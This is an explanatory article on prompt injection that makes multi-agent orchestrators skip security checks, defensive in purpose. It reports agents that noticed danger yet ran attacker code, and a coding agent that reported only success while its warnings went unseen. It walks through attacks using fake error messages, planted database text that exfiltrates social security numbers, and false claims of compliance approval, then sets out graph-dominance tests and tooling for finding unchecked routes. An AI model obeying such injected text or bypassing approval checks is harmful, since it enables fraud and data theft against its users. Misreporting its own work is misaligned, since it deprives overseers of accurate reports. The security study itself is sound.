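# Prompt injection that changes agent routing to skip security checks in multi-agent systems

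## How an orchestrator hands out work and where security checks sit

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents share the work on one task. An agent here is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and some tools. A tool is a program that the model can invoke to read or change something outside itself, such as a file, a database, a web page or a bank account. Many systems put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of splitting the task and deciding which agent works next. The rest are specialist agents, each with one role and its own tools. Some of these are checking agents, which only approve or refuse what the others propose.

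Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. In a multi-agent system, such text can change which agent the orchestrator calls. If it makes the orchestrator skip a checking agent, the attacker doesn't have to fool that agent, and the system may take an action the agent would have refused.

### One task, round by round

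Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* gives the usual reason for splitting work among agents, which is that complex tasks often exceed what one agent with many tools can handle. For example, a hypothetical assistant that pays a company's invoices has five agents.

| Agent | Role | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Reads the request and the replies so far, picks the next agent | The other four agents |
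| Reader | Opens invoices and extracts supplier, amount and account number | The mailbox and its attachments |
| Ledger agent | Looks up the order and the supplier's known bank details | The accounting database |
| Compliance agent | Approves or refuses each payment | The payment rules and the accounting database |
| Payment agent | Sends the money | The bank tool |

The company requires the compliance agent to approve every payment, and a person must also approve any payment above 5,000 euros. Payment is the sensitive action here, meaning one whose misuse does harm. In other systems, the sensitive action might be deleting records or sending data outside the company.

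Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay any invoices that arrived this morning, and there is one, for 1,840 euros from a paper supplier. The orchestrator's model receives the request, its own instructions and a short description of each agent. It returns the name of the agent to run first, the reader, and an instruction for it. Ordinary code starts the reader and adds its reply to the conversation. The model then processes the whole conversation again and names the next agent. In the second round it sends the supplier's details to the ledger agent, which finds a matching order. In the third it selects the compliance agent, which approves the payment. In the fourth it selects the payment agent, which uses the bank tool. In the fifth, no work remains and it stops.

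Each of those five choices is a routing decision: which agent to call next, or whether to stop. The passing of the task from one agent to another is a hand-off, and the sequence of agents and tools that the task actually passes through is its route. (Services that route a developer's requests to model providers are a different thing, with a different risk: in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) the router alters a harmless model response on its way back.)

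In the simplest version of this assistant, the compliance agent comes before the payment agent because a developer wrote that order into the orchestrator's instructions. The model will usually follow them, but it decides the order again in every round, based on everything in the conversation. By the second round, the conversation contains text from the invoice, which someone outside the company wrote.

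### How much of the route the model decides

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements of agents. In one, the agents take turns in a fixed order that the developer sets when building the system. No model makes routing decisions that injected text could change. Injected text can still change what an agent does during its turn, and the paper's attacks also worked on fixed-order systems.

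A central orchestrator is a single agent that chooses a suitable agent from all the others at each step. The invoice assistant described so far works this way.

The remaining arrangement adds a written record to the central orchestrator, and its best-known example is a research system from Microsoft that Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe in detail. It runs two loops. In the outer loop the orchestrator fills in a task ledger: facts it has, facts to look up, facts to derive, and educated guesses. From the ledger and the descriptions of its team it then writes a step-by-step plan. In the inner loop it answers five questions each round:

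- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should go next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

The answers about completion and the next agent are routing decisions. The answers about repetition and progress affect the route less directly, through a counter of stalled rounds. Once the counter passes a limit (two in the experiments), the orchestrator returns to the outer loop, reflects on what went wrong and revises the plan, while every agent clears its context and starts again.

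A plan that lists the compliance agent before the payment agent doesn't guarantee that they will run in that order. Fourney and colleagues treat the plan as a hint for the model, and neither the orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow it exactly. The plan can also change partway through a task, after a few rounds that seem to have failed.

Microsoft now offers this design ready-made. In July 2026, *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced that a set of patterns was stable, including "magentic", in which a manager model plans, assigns work and checks progress. The sample code caps the work at ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. These caps limit how long the team can run, but they don't require any particular agent to run. Everything between the goal and the answer is, in the announcement's words, "the manager's call". For workflows that should stay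 deterministic, Microsoft suggests running the agents in sequence or in parallel. The handoff pattern, also declared stable, has no orchestrator. According to Microsoft's documentation, its agents transfer control to each other based on context. Every agent therefore makes routing decisions, and anything an agent reads can affect them.

### Content and status reports

An orchestrator goes by what its agents send back, and Triedman and colleagues separate two kinds of information in those replies. Content is what an agent produces, such as the amount on the invoice or the number of the matching order. A status report is what an agent tells the orchestrator about its progress, errors or completion: the file wouldn't open, the supplier isn't in the database, the job is done. (Their own words for the pair are "data" and "metadata".)

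Routing depends heavily on status reports because an orchestrator that learns the reader agent has failed on a scanned invoice can try something else, whereas a rigid pipeline would stop. But status reports and file contents both reach the orchestrator's model as text, often in the same message, and a specialist agent that has opened an outsider's file may repeat part of it in its report. An invoice could contain a line that resembles an error message, or a note that compliance approval has already come through. If the reader passes either on, it looks to the orchestrator like a status report from one of its own agents. Triedman and colleagues got orchestrators to run an attacker's code by planting a fake error of this type in a file.

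### Direct and indirect injection, and the confused deputy

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker plants the instruction in content that the agent reads later, such as a web page or an email. *AgentVisor* (2026) makes the same distinction and assumes that the attacker can't modify the agent, its instructions or its tools, only the inputs that reach it. This assumption fits the invoice assistant well. An attacker needs an employee's login to attack the assistant directly, but can attack it indirectly by sending the company an invoice.

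Routing manipulation is prompt injection that changes a routing decision. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, list it among fourteen ways to attack a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. The system has an orchestrator and a compliance agent much like the ones above. In their version, injected instructions make the orchestrator send tasks to inappropriate agents, such as sending compliance-sensitive work to the code agent, which has no compliance rules to apply.

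A skipped check is easy to confuse with a check that runs but reaches the wrong verdict. Paul and Nandy open their paper with an example of the second failure, in which a tool returns text telling the compliance agent to approve all requests, the agent does so, and the orchestrator passes the bad approval along without checking it again. Making the compliance agent harder to fool can help prevent this, but it doesn't protect payments that never reach the agent.

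Computer security had a name for the underlying problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler was writing on behalf of a user who had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system allowed it because the compiler itself had permission. The company lost its billing information.

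Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission over the directory. The compiler had no way to keep them separate or specify which one it was using. He argues that it can't refuse to write to every file in that directory, because some users may have a legitimate reason to write there, and that refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and couldn't give it one for a file they had no authority to write to.

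A confused deputy is a component that is misled into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The payment agent fits this description because it has access to the bank, pays when the orchestrator tells it to, and can't tell whether the request originated with the employee or with a line in an invoice. Triedman and colleagues explicitly make the link to Hardy. In their account, the specialist agents are the deputies, because the attacker's request goes in as text in a file and comes out as the output of an agent that the rest of the system trusts.

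### What sets a check off

A check is any step that can refuse an action. A checking agent can interpret loose wording, for example to judge whether the description on an invoice plausibly fits the order, but it's a language model and may be reading hostile text as it does so. Ordinary code can compare an account number with the one on record and gives the same answer every time, but it only enforces rules that somebody thought to write down. A person can phone the supplier, but people are slow and get tired of approving things.

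Whether routing manipulation can skip a check depends less on the kind of check than on what triggers it. Some checks run only when called, like the compliance agent in the simplest version of the invoice assistant. Others run whenever the action is attempted. For example, a few lines of code inside the bank tool could compare account numbers before every transfer, whichever agent requested it and however the task was routed.

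The same product can contain both, and a developer can easily mistake one for the other. In the software kit that OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents, a "guardrail" is an automatic check, and where it runs depends on where the developer attaches it:

- An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in the chain.
- An output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output.
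- A tool guardrail runs on the tool that carries it.
- Human approval pauses the run at the tool call, even when the call happens after a hand-off or inside a nested agent.

In the invoice assistant, an input guardrail would check the employee's request but miss the invoice, which enters later through the reader. An output guardrail would check the final message, after the money has gone out. OpenAI warns against relying on these two guardrails alone when a manager agent runs the workflow, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. This advice is close to complete mediation, an old principle of computer security.

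Human approval can be enforced by a tool or depend on the orchestrator's routing. Suppose the bank tool holds any payment above 5,000 euros until a person decides, but the compliance rule exists only in the orchestrator's instructions. If text injected through an invoice makes the orchestrator go straight from the ledger agent to the payment agent, a 7,000-euro payment still waits for a person, but a 4,900-euro payment goes out unchecked. If the compliance agent is instead responsible for asking the person, skipping that agent skips both checks, and the 7,000-euro payment goes out too. The written policy is the same in both designs, so a reviewer who reads only the policy won't see the difference.

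### Three conditions for the attack

A changed route gets a sensitive action past a check when three things are true together:

1. Untrusted text reaches the routing decision.
2. The check runs only if something calls it.
3. The action is possible without the check.

The simplest version of the invoice assistant meets all of them for any payment up to 5,000 euros. The reader's reply carries invoice text into the orchestrator's conversation, the compliance agent runs only when called, and the bank tool will make a payment even if the payment agent has received nothing from the compliance agent.

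Removing any one of these conditions stops this particular attack, though other attacks may still work. If the developer fixes the order of the agents in code, text in the invoice can't change which agent runs next. If the compliance rules run inside the bank tool, the orchestrator can't skip them by leaving out a separate call.

Even if a security check runs only when the orchestrator calls it, the system can still block an action that hasn't been checked. For example, the compliance agent could wait for the orchestrator's call while the bank tool rejects any payment that arrives without proof of compliance approval. An attacker could still make the orchestrator skip the compliance agent, but the payment would not go through. The rejection would be a nuisance, and may be costly for a company with bills due, but no money would be stolen.

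### Microsoft's name for it

The closest industry term is "agent flow manipulation", from *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues that Microsoft published in April 2025. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, compiled the taxonomy from internal testing, reviews with other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside practitioners. The whitepaper defines agent flow manipulation as an attacker compromising some part of the system "to subvert the flow of the agent system", whether by ending it, redirecting it or altering it some other way. The first impact listed is bypassing part of the flow to get around a security control. Bryan, Severi and colleagues expect the problem in systems whose flow is dynamic and in those spread over several machines or networks.

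The category is wider than routing manipulation. It includes tampering with the agent framework and with network traffic, neither of which needs a prompt. In the sample scenario, an attacker's prompt leads an agent to end its output with the word STOP, which the framework treats as a command, and the whole process finishes early. The framework's ordinary code matched a keyword in the output of a model that had read hostile text, so untrusted text can affect routing even in a system that routes entirely by code. An early stop would help an attacker where the action comes before the check, as when a reviewer is due to look over a report that another agent has already sent out. In the invoice assistant, though, stopping before the compliance agent also means stopping before the payment.

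Bryan and colleagues come closer to the case of the skipped compliance agent in their entry on compromised agents, which lists as a possible impact a flow that bypasses other agents "specifically designed to act as security controls". Under "control flow control", they recommend safeguards that steer the flow deterministically and ensure that key agents take part. They acknowledge that these safeguards remove some of the autonomy that made people want agents in the first place.

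Microsoft later acknowledged that its April 2025 taxonomy was largely a forecast. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) presented a second version after a year of attacks on deployed systems. The announcement names flow manipulation among the original categories and describes seven additions, without mentioning any removals or mergers. Two of the additions are relevant to routing. "Inter-agent trust escalation" covers a compromised agent that claims a false identity or inflated permissions to an orchestrator that doesn't verify them. Microsoft compares this to a confused deputy attack in which the confusion is induced through language. "Capability / architecture disclosure" covers agents that reveal how they are set up, including what triggers human approval. For example, an attacker who learns that the invoice assistant asks a person only above 5,000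 euros can send an invoice below that amount to avoid the check.

The announcement doesn't list flow manipulation by name among its findings from that year of testing, so it doesn't show how often testers achieved it. The failure they exploited most consistently was bypass of human approval. They wore people down with requests, built up to a harmful result through steps that each looked too small to review, and manipulated what Microsoft calls "probabilistic invocation", which presumably means that a model decided whether to ask for approval at all. If so, the human reviewer can be skipped in the same way as the compliance agent. Microsoft proposes making the invocation deterministic.

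## Finding the routes that reach a sensitive action without a check

A reviewer can find the routes around a check before anyone attacks the system. The method is to draw every path the software permits, including paths the orchestrator's model would never normally choose, and see whether any of them reaches the sensitive action without passing through the check. It has five steps:

1. List the sensitive actions.
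2. For each one, list every component that can perform it, including components that merely hold the credential for it.
3. Draw every hand-off that the code permits.
4. Add retries, fallbacks, error handling, direct entry points and early stops.
5. Test whether the check dominates the action, meaning that every route to the action passes through the check.

### Drawing the map

The first step, listing the sensitive actions, needs someone who understands the business, because software that searches for them finds far too many. AgentSecGraph, the analyser presented in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), picked out 23,866 candidate operations in 65 code repositories, an average of about 367 each. In the invoice assistant, payment is the obvious entry, but a change to a supplier's bank details is easier to miss. The ledger agent only needs to read the accounting database, but if its login also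 allows writing, an attacker could use it to replace the account number that the compliance agent relies on. The list should therefore include any action that can change the data a check relies on. Payments above 5,000 euros and payments up to that amount should be separate entries, since only the larger ones need a person's approval.

For the second step, an agent's configured tool list doesn't reliably show what the agent can do. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph of all permitted interactions from such lists, but warns that real systems don't enforce authentication and authorisation on tool access. Searching for the credential itself is safer. If the bank key is in an environment variable, any agent that can run code in that environment can use it, even if its tool list doesn't include the bank.

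*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's production database and every backup within seconds while trying to fix a configuration error. The incident involved no prompt injection. The paper attributes it to a credential with too many privileges and the lack of a human confirmation step.

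The third step includes every hand-off the code allows, which may be many more than the instructions describe. If the orchestrator can name any agent, it gets a line to every agent. If agents transfer control among themselves, each gets a line to every agent it can name. An orchestrator may also have its own tools, which Chen and colleagues treat as a defect. If it has the bank tool, the shortest route to a payment contains no hand-off.

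The fourth step adds the paths developers tend to leave out of their diagrams. If the bank tool times out and the framework restarts the payment agent, the second attempt doesn't go back through compliance, even when the orchestrator has written a new instruction for that attempt. Retries can also repeat a harmful action, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops that trigger costly or state-changing actions with no effective limit. A fallback might let the task continue when the compliance agent's model is unavailable.

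A scheduled job that starts the payment agent directly is another entry point, and so is a run that resumes from saved state. Chen and colleagues found that the TradingAgents project resumed runs from a checkpoint saved under a differently shaped graph. If the invoice assistant had a similar bug, a run paused before the company added the compliance agent might resume past the point where the compliance check now belongs.

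If a workflow releases its output when it stops, stopping early can skip a check. In the OpenAIWorkshop project, Chen and colleagues found a workflow that returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. The maintainers have since fixed it. A draft-and-review loop can easily fail this way, for example if it reaches its maximum number of rounds just after a revision. An attacker who found such a loop would only need to keep the revisions going until it reached that limit.

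### Testing for dominance

Formally, the map is a directed graph G = (V, E), where V contains the agents, tools, checks and sensitive actions, and E contains an edge from u to v whenever the software lets control pass from u to v. Let s be the start and a the sensitive action. If tasks can enter the system in several places, s has an edge to each of them. A step d dominates a if every path from s to a passes through d.

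We can test this by deleting d and its edges, then searching from s for a. If the search reaches a, the path it took is a route around the check. If it doesn't, every path from s to a in the original graph goes through d. Loops aren't a problem, because the search needs to visit each node only once. We should first confirm that a is reachable in the complete graph, because an unreachable action passes the test for any d. In a working product, an unreachable action usually means somebody forgot to draw an edge.

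*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for human approval. The program deletes every step at which a person approves something, then reports any sensitive tool that is still reachable, along with the path. It accepts any human step on the route, so a payment would pass the test even if the person had only approved the wording of an email earlier in the run. A reviewer can test for one particular check by deleting only that check.

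The search treats every permitted path as possible, even if the model would be very unlikely to take it. This assumption produces false alarms in ordinary bug-hunting, but it is right for routing manipulation because the attacker is trying to get the model onto a path it would otherwise avoid. Paths that are blocked by code, for instance with a limit on the amount, are still false alarms.

### Sixteen routes to one payment

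In the simplest version of the invoice assistant, the orchestrator can call any agent at any time. Deleting the compliance agent leaves the route from the orchestrator to the payment agent to the bank tool intact, so the compliance agent doesn't dominate the payment.

Counting the possible routes gives an idea of how little this arrangement restricts the orchestrator. Suppose the orchestrator can call the reader, ledger and compliance agents in any order, each at most once, and can call the payment agent at any point.

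| Agents called before the payment agent | Sequences without compliance | Sequences with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1: straight to payment | 0 |
| One | 2: reader; ledger | 1: compliance |
| Two | 2: reader, ledger; ledger, reader | 4: compliance and one other agent, in either order |
| Three | 0 | 6: all three agents, in any order |
| Total | 5 | 11 |

There are 3!/(3 − k)! ways to call k of the three agents in order, which gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 sequences for k from 0 to 3. Of these, 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 leave out compliance and use only the other two agents.

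An attacker needs only one of the five unchecked routes and can aim for it, so the chance of a successful attack isn't 5 in 16. The reader comes before the compliance agent in only four of the other eleven routes. In the remaining seven, the compliance agent has to judge a payment without the details from the invoice. If the orchestrator can call the same agent repeatedly, the number of sequences grows without limit unless something caps the rounds. The deletion test avoids this problem because it works on the graph without listing the routes.

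### Two repairs

One repair is to remove the orchestrator's edge to the payment agent and let only the compliance agent hand over to it. Deleting the compliance agent would then cut off the payment agent, so the check dominates the payment agent. Of the sixteen sequences, only the five that end with compliance remain possible.

Now suppose the company adds a code agent to reformat bank statements. It doesn't have the bank tool, but it runs on a server where it can read the bank credential, so a program it writes could send a transfer. The compliance agent still dominates the payment agent, but it no longer dominates the payment itself, because the orchestrator can call the code agent directly. A reviewer who tested only whether the compliance agent dominates the payment agent would see no change and approve the new design.

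The other repair moves the credential into a gateway, a program outside the agents that makes all payments on their behalf. The payment agent and the code agent can both send it requests, but neither can reach the bank directly. Deleting the gateway would leave no path to the payment, so the gateway dominates the payment. This stays true however many agents the company adds, as long as none of them gets its own copy of the credential. The gateway must also apply the payment rules itself or refuse payments that compliance hasn't approved.

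*SafeClaw-R* (2026), a design for multi-agent personal assistants, applies a similar rule to the whole graph. Every node that does work must have a matching enforcement node before it. In one example, a check for personal data runs between the agent that summarises an email and the agent that sends the summary. Developers have more checks to build and maintain under this rule, but they have to think about an agent's check when they add the agent.

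### What dominance leaves unproved

Dominance proves that every route passes through the check, but not that the check approved the action. After the first repair, the compliance agent could refuse a payment and still hand the task to the payment agent. The reviewer can include the verdict in the map by splitting the compliance agent into two nodes, one for approval and one for refusal, and connecting only the approval node to the payment agent. This split is accurate only if ordinary code reads the verdict and chooses the edge. If the compliance agent's model chooses the next agent, the refusal node also needs an edge to the payment agent.

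A route can pass through the check and still end in a payment that the check did not approve. Suppose the compliance agent approves the 1,840-euro invoice, but the payment agent, which can see a second invoice in the conversation, sends 4,900 euros to another account. Preventing this requires an approval record, a verifiable statement that the check approved one exact action. In this case, the record would include the amount and the account number.

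Finally, the attacker may have deceived the checking agent, as in Paul and Nandy's example of a tool that tells the compliance agent to approve everything. The route then looks normal. A harmful run can also follow a normal route in the email assistant that He and colleagues analyse, which has no checking agent. When the assistant replies automatically, a listener passes the email to a classifier, then a responder writes an answer and a sending tool delivers it. A malicious email that makes the responder send false information follows the same route. He and colleagues' monitor therefore also examines the content of messages and the parameters of tool calls, such as the recipient's address. Their tests on artificial traces from two systems show that harmful and harmless runs can share a route, but not how often this happens.

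### Tools that read the graph from source code

Since 2025, researchers have published several tools that recover an agent system's graph from its code. The graph can be used to test whether the check dominates the sensitive action, meaning that every route to the action passes through the check. A missing edge is the most serious error for this test because it can hide a route around the check, while an extra edge only causes a false alarm.

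In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) map the agents, tools, hand-offs and data flows in a program, and record whether each transfer has a guard. Their analyser flagged 238 of 5,399 Python projects as ones where prompt text could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. They inspected 100 of the reports by hand and found 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 wrong reports, the analyser traced the path correctly but misjudged the final action, for instance by treating a read-only database query as dangerous. They also inspected 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The main causes were custom wrappers around commands and tools, and tools or orchestration that programs set up in non-standard ways at run time.

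The query, as the paper defines it, reports a path whether or not it has a guard, so the 238 projects aren't a count of skippable checks. The graph does contain what a dominance test would need, unlike the output of some simpler scanners. SplxAI's *Introducing Agentic Radar* describes an open-source scanner that draws the workflow and lists vulnerabilities in its tools. In a comparison on 60 projects by Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentFlow, Agentic Radar failed on 29, recovered no guards, and found a median of two edges per project, against 28 for AgentFlow. Another scanner, Agent-Wiz, ran on all 60 but found a median of no edges. A check that is missing from the graph can't be tested, though having more edges doesn't make a graph correct.

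Chen and colleagues look for design bugs more generally. They tested their analyser, APSIS, on 135 workflows with known bugs and on the corrected version of each. It caught 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When it used only the shape of the workflow graph, it caught 50%. The rest depended on details such as which inputs a step requires or how parallel steps merge their results.

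The frameworks' own validators caught none of the 135. Chen and colleagues also asked three language models to review the workflows. The models caught 77% to 88% of the bugs but also flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected versions, so having a model review the map is a poor substitute for the deletion test. Most of the bugs were problems like endless loops and lost data, so the scores don't show how well APSIS finds skipped checks. When APSIS can't tell from the code where an edge leads, it assumes the edge is unsafe, which is the right choice for security.

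Agentproof is the closest match to the dominance test, but the evidence for it is thin. Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects. Ten of the 18 failed on human approval, but on a simpler check for whether the workflow has a human step anywhere. In LangGraph, a popular agent framework, Agentproof recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would overlook a step called "manager_approval" and raise a false alarm. More worryingly, it would presumably count a step called "humanize_text" as a human step. Its results also don't cover a graph that changes while the system runs, unless someone repeats the analysis after each change.

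Rules written in Agentproof's separate language for the order of events can miss an unapproved action. One sample policy is meant to ensure that software deployments are approved, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment. As the paper defines that type of rule, the program registers a violation only if a second deployment begins before the first is approved, so a single unapproved deployment would pass. The deletion test is better for a check that must come before the action.

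A route on the map may not be exploitable, perhaps because a guardrail blocks it, so *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces paths from entry points to critical operations and then runs the agent to confirm them. Xavier and colleagues concede that a short script can run an individual check like the deletion test, and that their tool is valuable largely because it extracts graphs from different frameworks. For a single system, a reviewer can draw the graph by hand from the code and the list of credentials, and rerun the script whenever someone adds an agent, a tool or a key.

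## How injected text changes which agent is called

A route around a security check helps an attacker only if the orchestrator takes it. The orchestrator's model chooses the next agent based on the text it has received so far, and that text comes through five channels.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Why the orchestrator acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone with a login, and the author of anything the user pastes in | Carrying out the request is its job |
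| Content that agents read | Anyone who can send a file, edit a web page or fill in a database field | It needs the content to decide what to do next |
| Status and error reports | The specialist agents, which may repeat an outsider's text | It usually can't see for itself what happened |
| Agent descriptions | Whoever develops or publishes each agent | Before the first call, it has little else to go on |
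| Displayed names and brands | Whoever sets up the list of agents or can alter it | The name seems to show how capable or trustworthy the agent is |

These channels often overlap in a single reply, but different people can write to each one, so a developer who closes one can't assume the others are safe.

### The user's request

An attacker with a login can type the injection directly. For example, a dishonest employee could tell the invoice assistant that the compliance team has already phoned to approve a payment, which gives the orchestrator a reason to skip the compliance agent. An honest employee could pass on the same claim by pasting in an email from the supplier.

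Models refuse some requests that are obviously harmful. Triedman and colleagues directly asked multi-agent systems to run code that would give someone else control of the user's computer. Systems using OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran the code. Those using GPT-4o-mini refused 86% of the time and ran it 6% of the time. Systems using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash never refused, and ran the code 37% and 41% of the time, respectively. A request to skip a compliance step sounds far more innocent, so a model that refuses to run such code might still agree to skip the step.

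If the assistant can read only what the current user may read, an attacker with few permissions gains little by asking it directly. The attacker can instead plant text where the assistant will find it while working for someone with more access.

### Content that agents read

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a system that answers questions about a company's employees. An orchestrator can call two specialist agents, one that queries a database and one that sends emails. The database has a public table, which includes each employee's department, and a private table containing social security numbers. The query agent can read the private table only when the user has permission, and otherwise can't tell that the table exists.

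The attacker has no such permission but can get text into the department field of the public table. The paper leaves open how, and suggests a junior employee with write access or a customer complaint that the company's software files automatically. The attack then takes four steps:

1. A user with permission asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The query agent reads the planted text along with the departments, and fetches the social security numbers.
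3. Its reply gives the orchestrator the numbers and an instruction to send them to an outside address.
4. The orchestrator calls the email agent, which sends them.

None of the five questions in the experiment involved sending an email. The user's request needed only the query agent, but the injection made the orchestrator also call the email agent. Access control worked as designed, because the user had permission to read the private table.

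Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one that used the layout of the database and one that didn't. They tested every version with the five questions and three database sizes, repeating each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address. The ranges below cover the three database sizes.

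| Model | Queries per successful attack, layout known | Queries per successful attack, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 (the paper also gives 13 for the largest database) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 1 success in 1,500 runs | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

Even a low success rate can matter when many people use the system. Naik and colleagues calculate that if the attack succeeds once in 500 queries, a company with 100 employees could lose the data within five days, assuming each employee makes about one query a day that brings up the planted text.

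Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised the planted text as suspicious. It did much worse in a variant without the email agent, where the attack tried to copy the private data into the public table. When the attacker knew the layout, this succeeded about once in every 9 to 12 queries. Naik and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model wary of suspicious email addresses in particular, though they didn't test this. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that refuses to email data would also refuse to make an unusual payment.

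They also mixed models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the specialist agents, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator did not detect it. When the roles were reversed, the attack never succeeded in four of the six conditions. For the invoice assistant, this suggests that the reader agent needs a strong model at least as much as the orchestrator does. But all five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

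### Status and error reports

Orchestrators respond to a reported failure by trying another approach, so they may abandon the expected route when a specialist agent passes on a fake error. The fake error can also include a suggested alternative route.

Triedman and colleagues tested this in March 2025. They planted fake error messages indicating that the system could read a file only by running it. In the basic version, the file-reading agent passes on the error, and the orchestrator calls the code-running agent, which runs the attacker's program. In the web version, the system first visits a page that leads it to download a file, then opens or runs the file.

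The experiment tested three open-source frameworks, Microsoft's AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with few changes to their default settings. AutoGen ran separately with the Magentic-One orchestrator, a simpler orchestrator called Selector that has no task ledger, and a fixed order of agents. There were three versions of the fake error and two wordings of the user's request, with ten runs of each combination, so each figure below is based on about 60 runs. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate for the web version, and the second is the rate for a file already on the user's computer.

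| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% / 97% | 88% / 35% | 88% / 97% | 33% / 3% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% / 95% | 98% / 70% | 78% / 70% | 38% / 20% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% / 87% | 100% / 68% | 73% / 77% | 60% / 0% |
| CrewAI | 62% / 68% | 43% / 48% | Incompatible | Incompatible |
| MetaGPT | 90% / 8% | 88% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 2% / 0% |

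The paper's headline averages for the web version range from 45% to 64%, but the means of these rows range from 48.5% to 76.5%. For all three AutoGen arrangements, the published web averages match the means for the local file, and vice versa. The paper probably has the two sets swapped, so the figures for individual models are safer to use.

As a baseline, Triedman and colleagues tried three injection templates from earlier research, which succeeded 0% or 1% of the time wherever the paper gives a figure. The comparison is evidence that these models were far more likely to follow an instruction when it looked like part of an error. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that their attack, which they call control-flow hijacking, is a different threat from indirect prompt injection. Their fake errors are also instructions planted in content, so they are indirect prompt injection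 in the ordinary sense.

The attack also worked when a web page contained only a screenshot of the malicious page, with success rates as high as 65%. A filter that scans only text would miss this kind of attack.

The attack worked on the fixed-order teams because the agent that runs code got its turn anyway. For three of the four models, the web attack succeeded more often with the fixed order than with either of AutoGen's orchestrators. A fixed order can guarantee that the compliance agent runs before the payment agent, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing its tools when its turn comes.

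### When one agent refuses and the system carries on

In several of Triedman and colleagues' runs, an agent identified the danger but the system still ran the harmful code. In one CrewAI run, the orchestrator judged that running the file might be unsafe and set out to find a safe way to read it. It created a harmless dummy file to practise on, noticed that this wasn't the file the user wanted, then returned to the original and ran the attacker's code.

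In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning that it was dangerous and shouldn't be run, and the code-running agent ran it.

Other CrewAI runs failed because a warning never reached the orchestrator. The coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and added warnings to the code, but reported to the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the code. The compliance agent could fail in the same way if it wrote its objections in a long document and reported only that the review was complete. A developer can avoid this by putting the verdict in a separate field that ordinary code reads.

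### Whether false reports still work on current models

The models in that experiment date from 2024, so its success rates don't describe current systems, but there is other evidence that the method still works on later models. Trail of Bits, a security company, released working demonstrations with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025). *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that evade defences in which a model checks whether each call to an agent serves the user's goal, even when the checking model is advanced. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) describes an August 2026 report which found that misleading errors can still steer a current coding agent, though fatherlinux's own eight trials didn't get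 the agent to run the attacker's code.

The closest replication on current models tested false information without fake errors. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a folder of genuine ones and asked coding agents questions about its contents. Each forgery had two visible flaws. It was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

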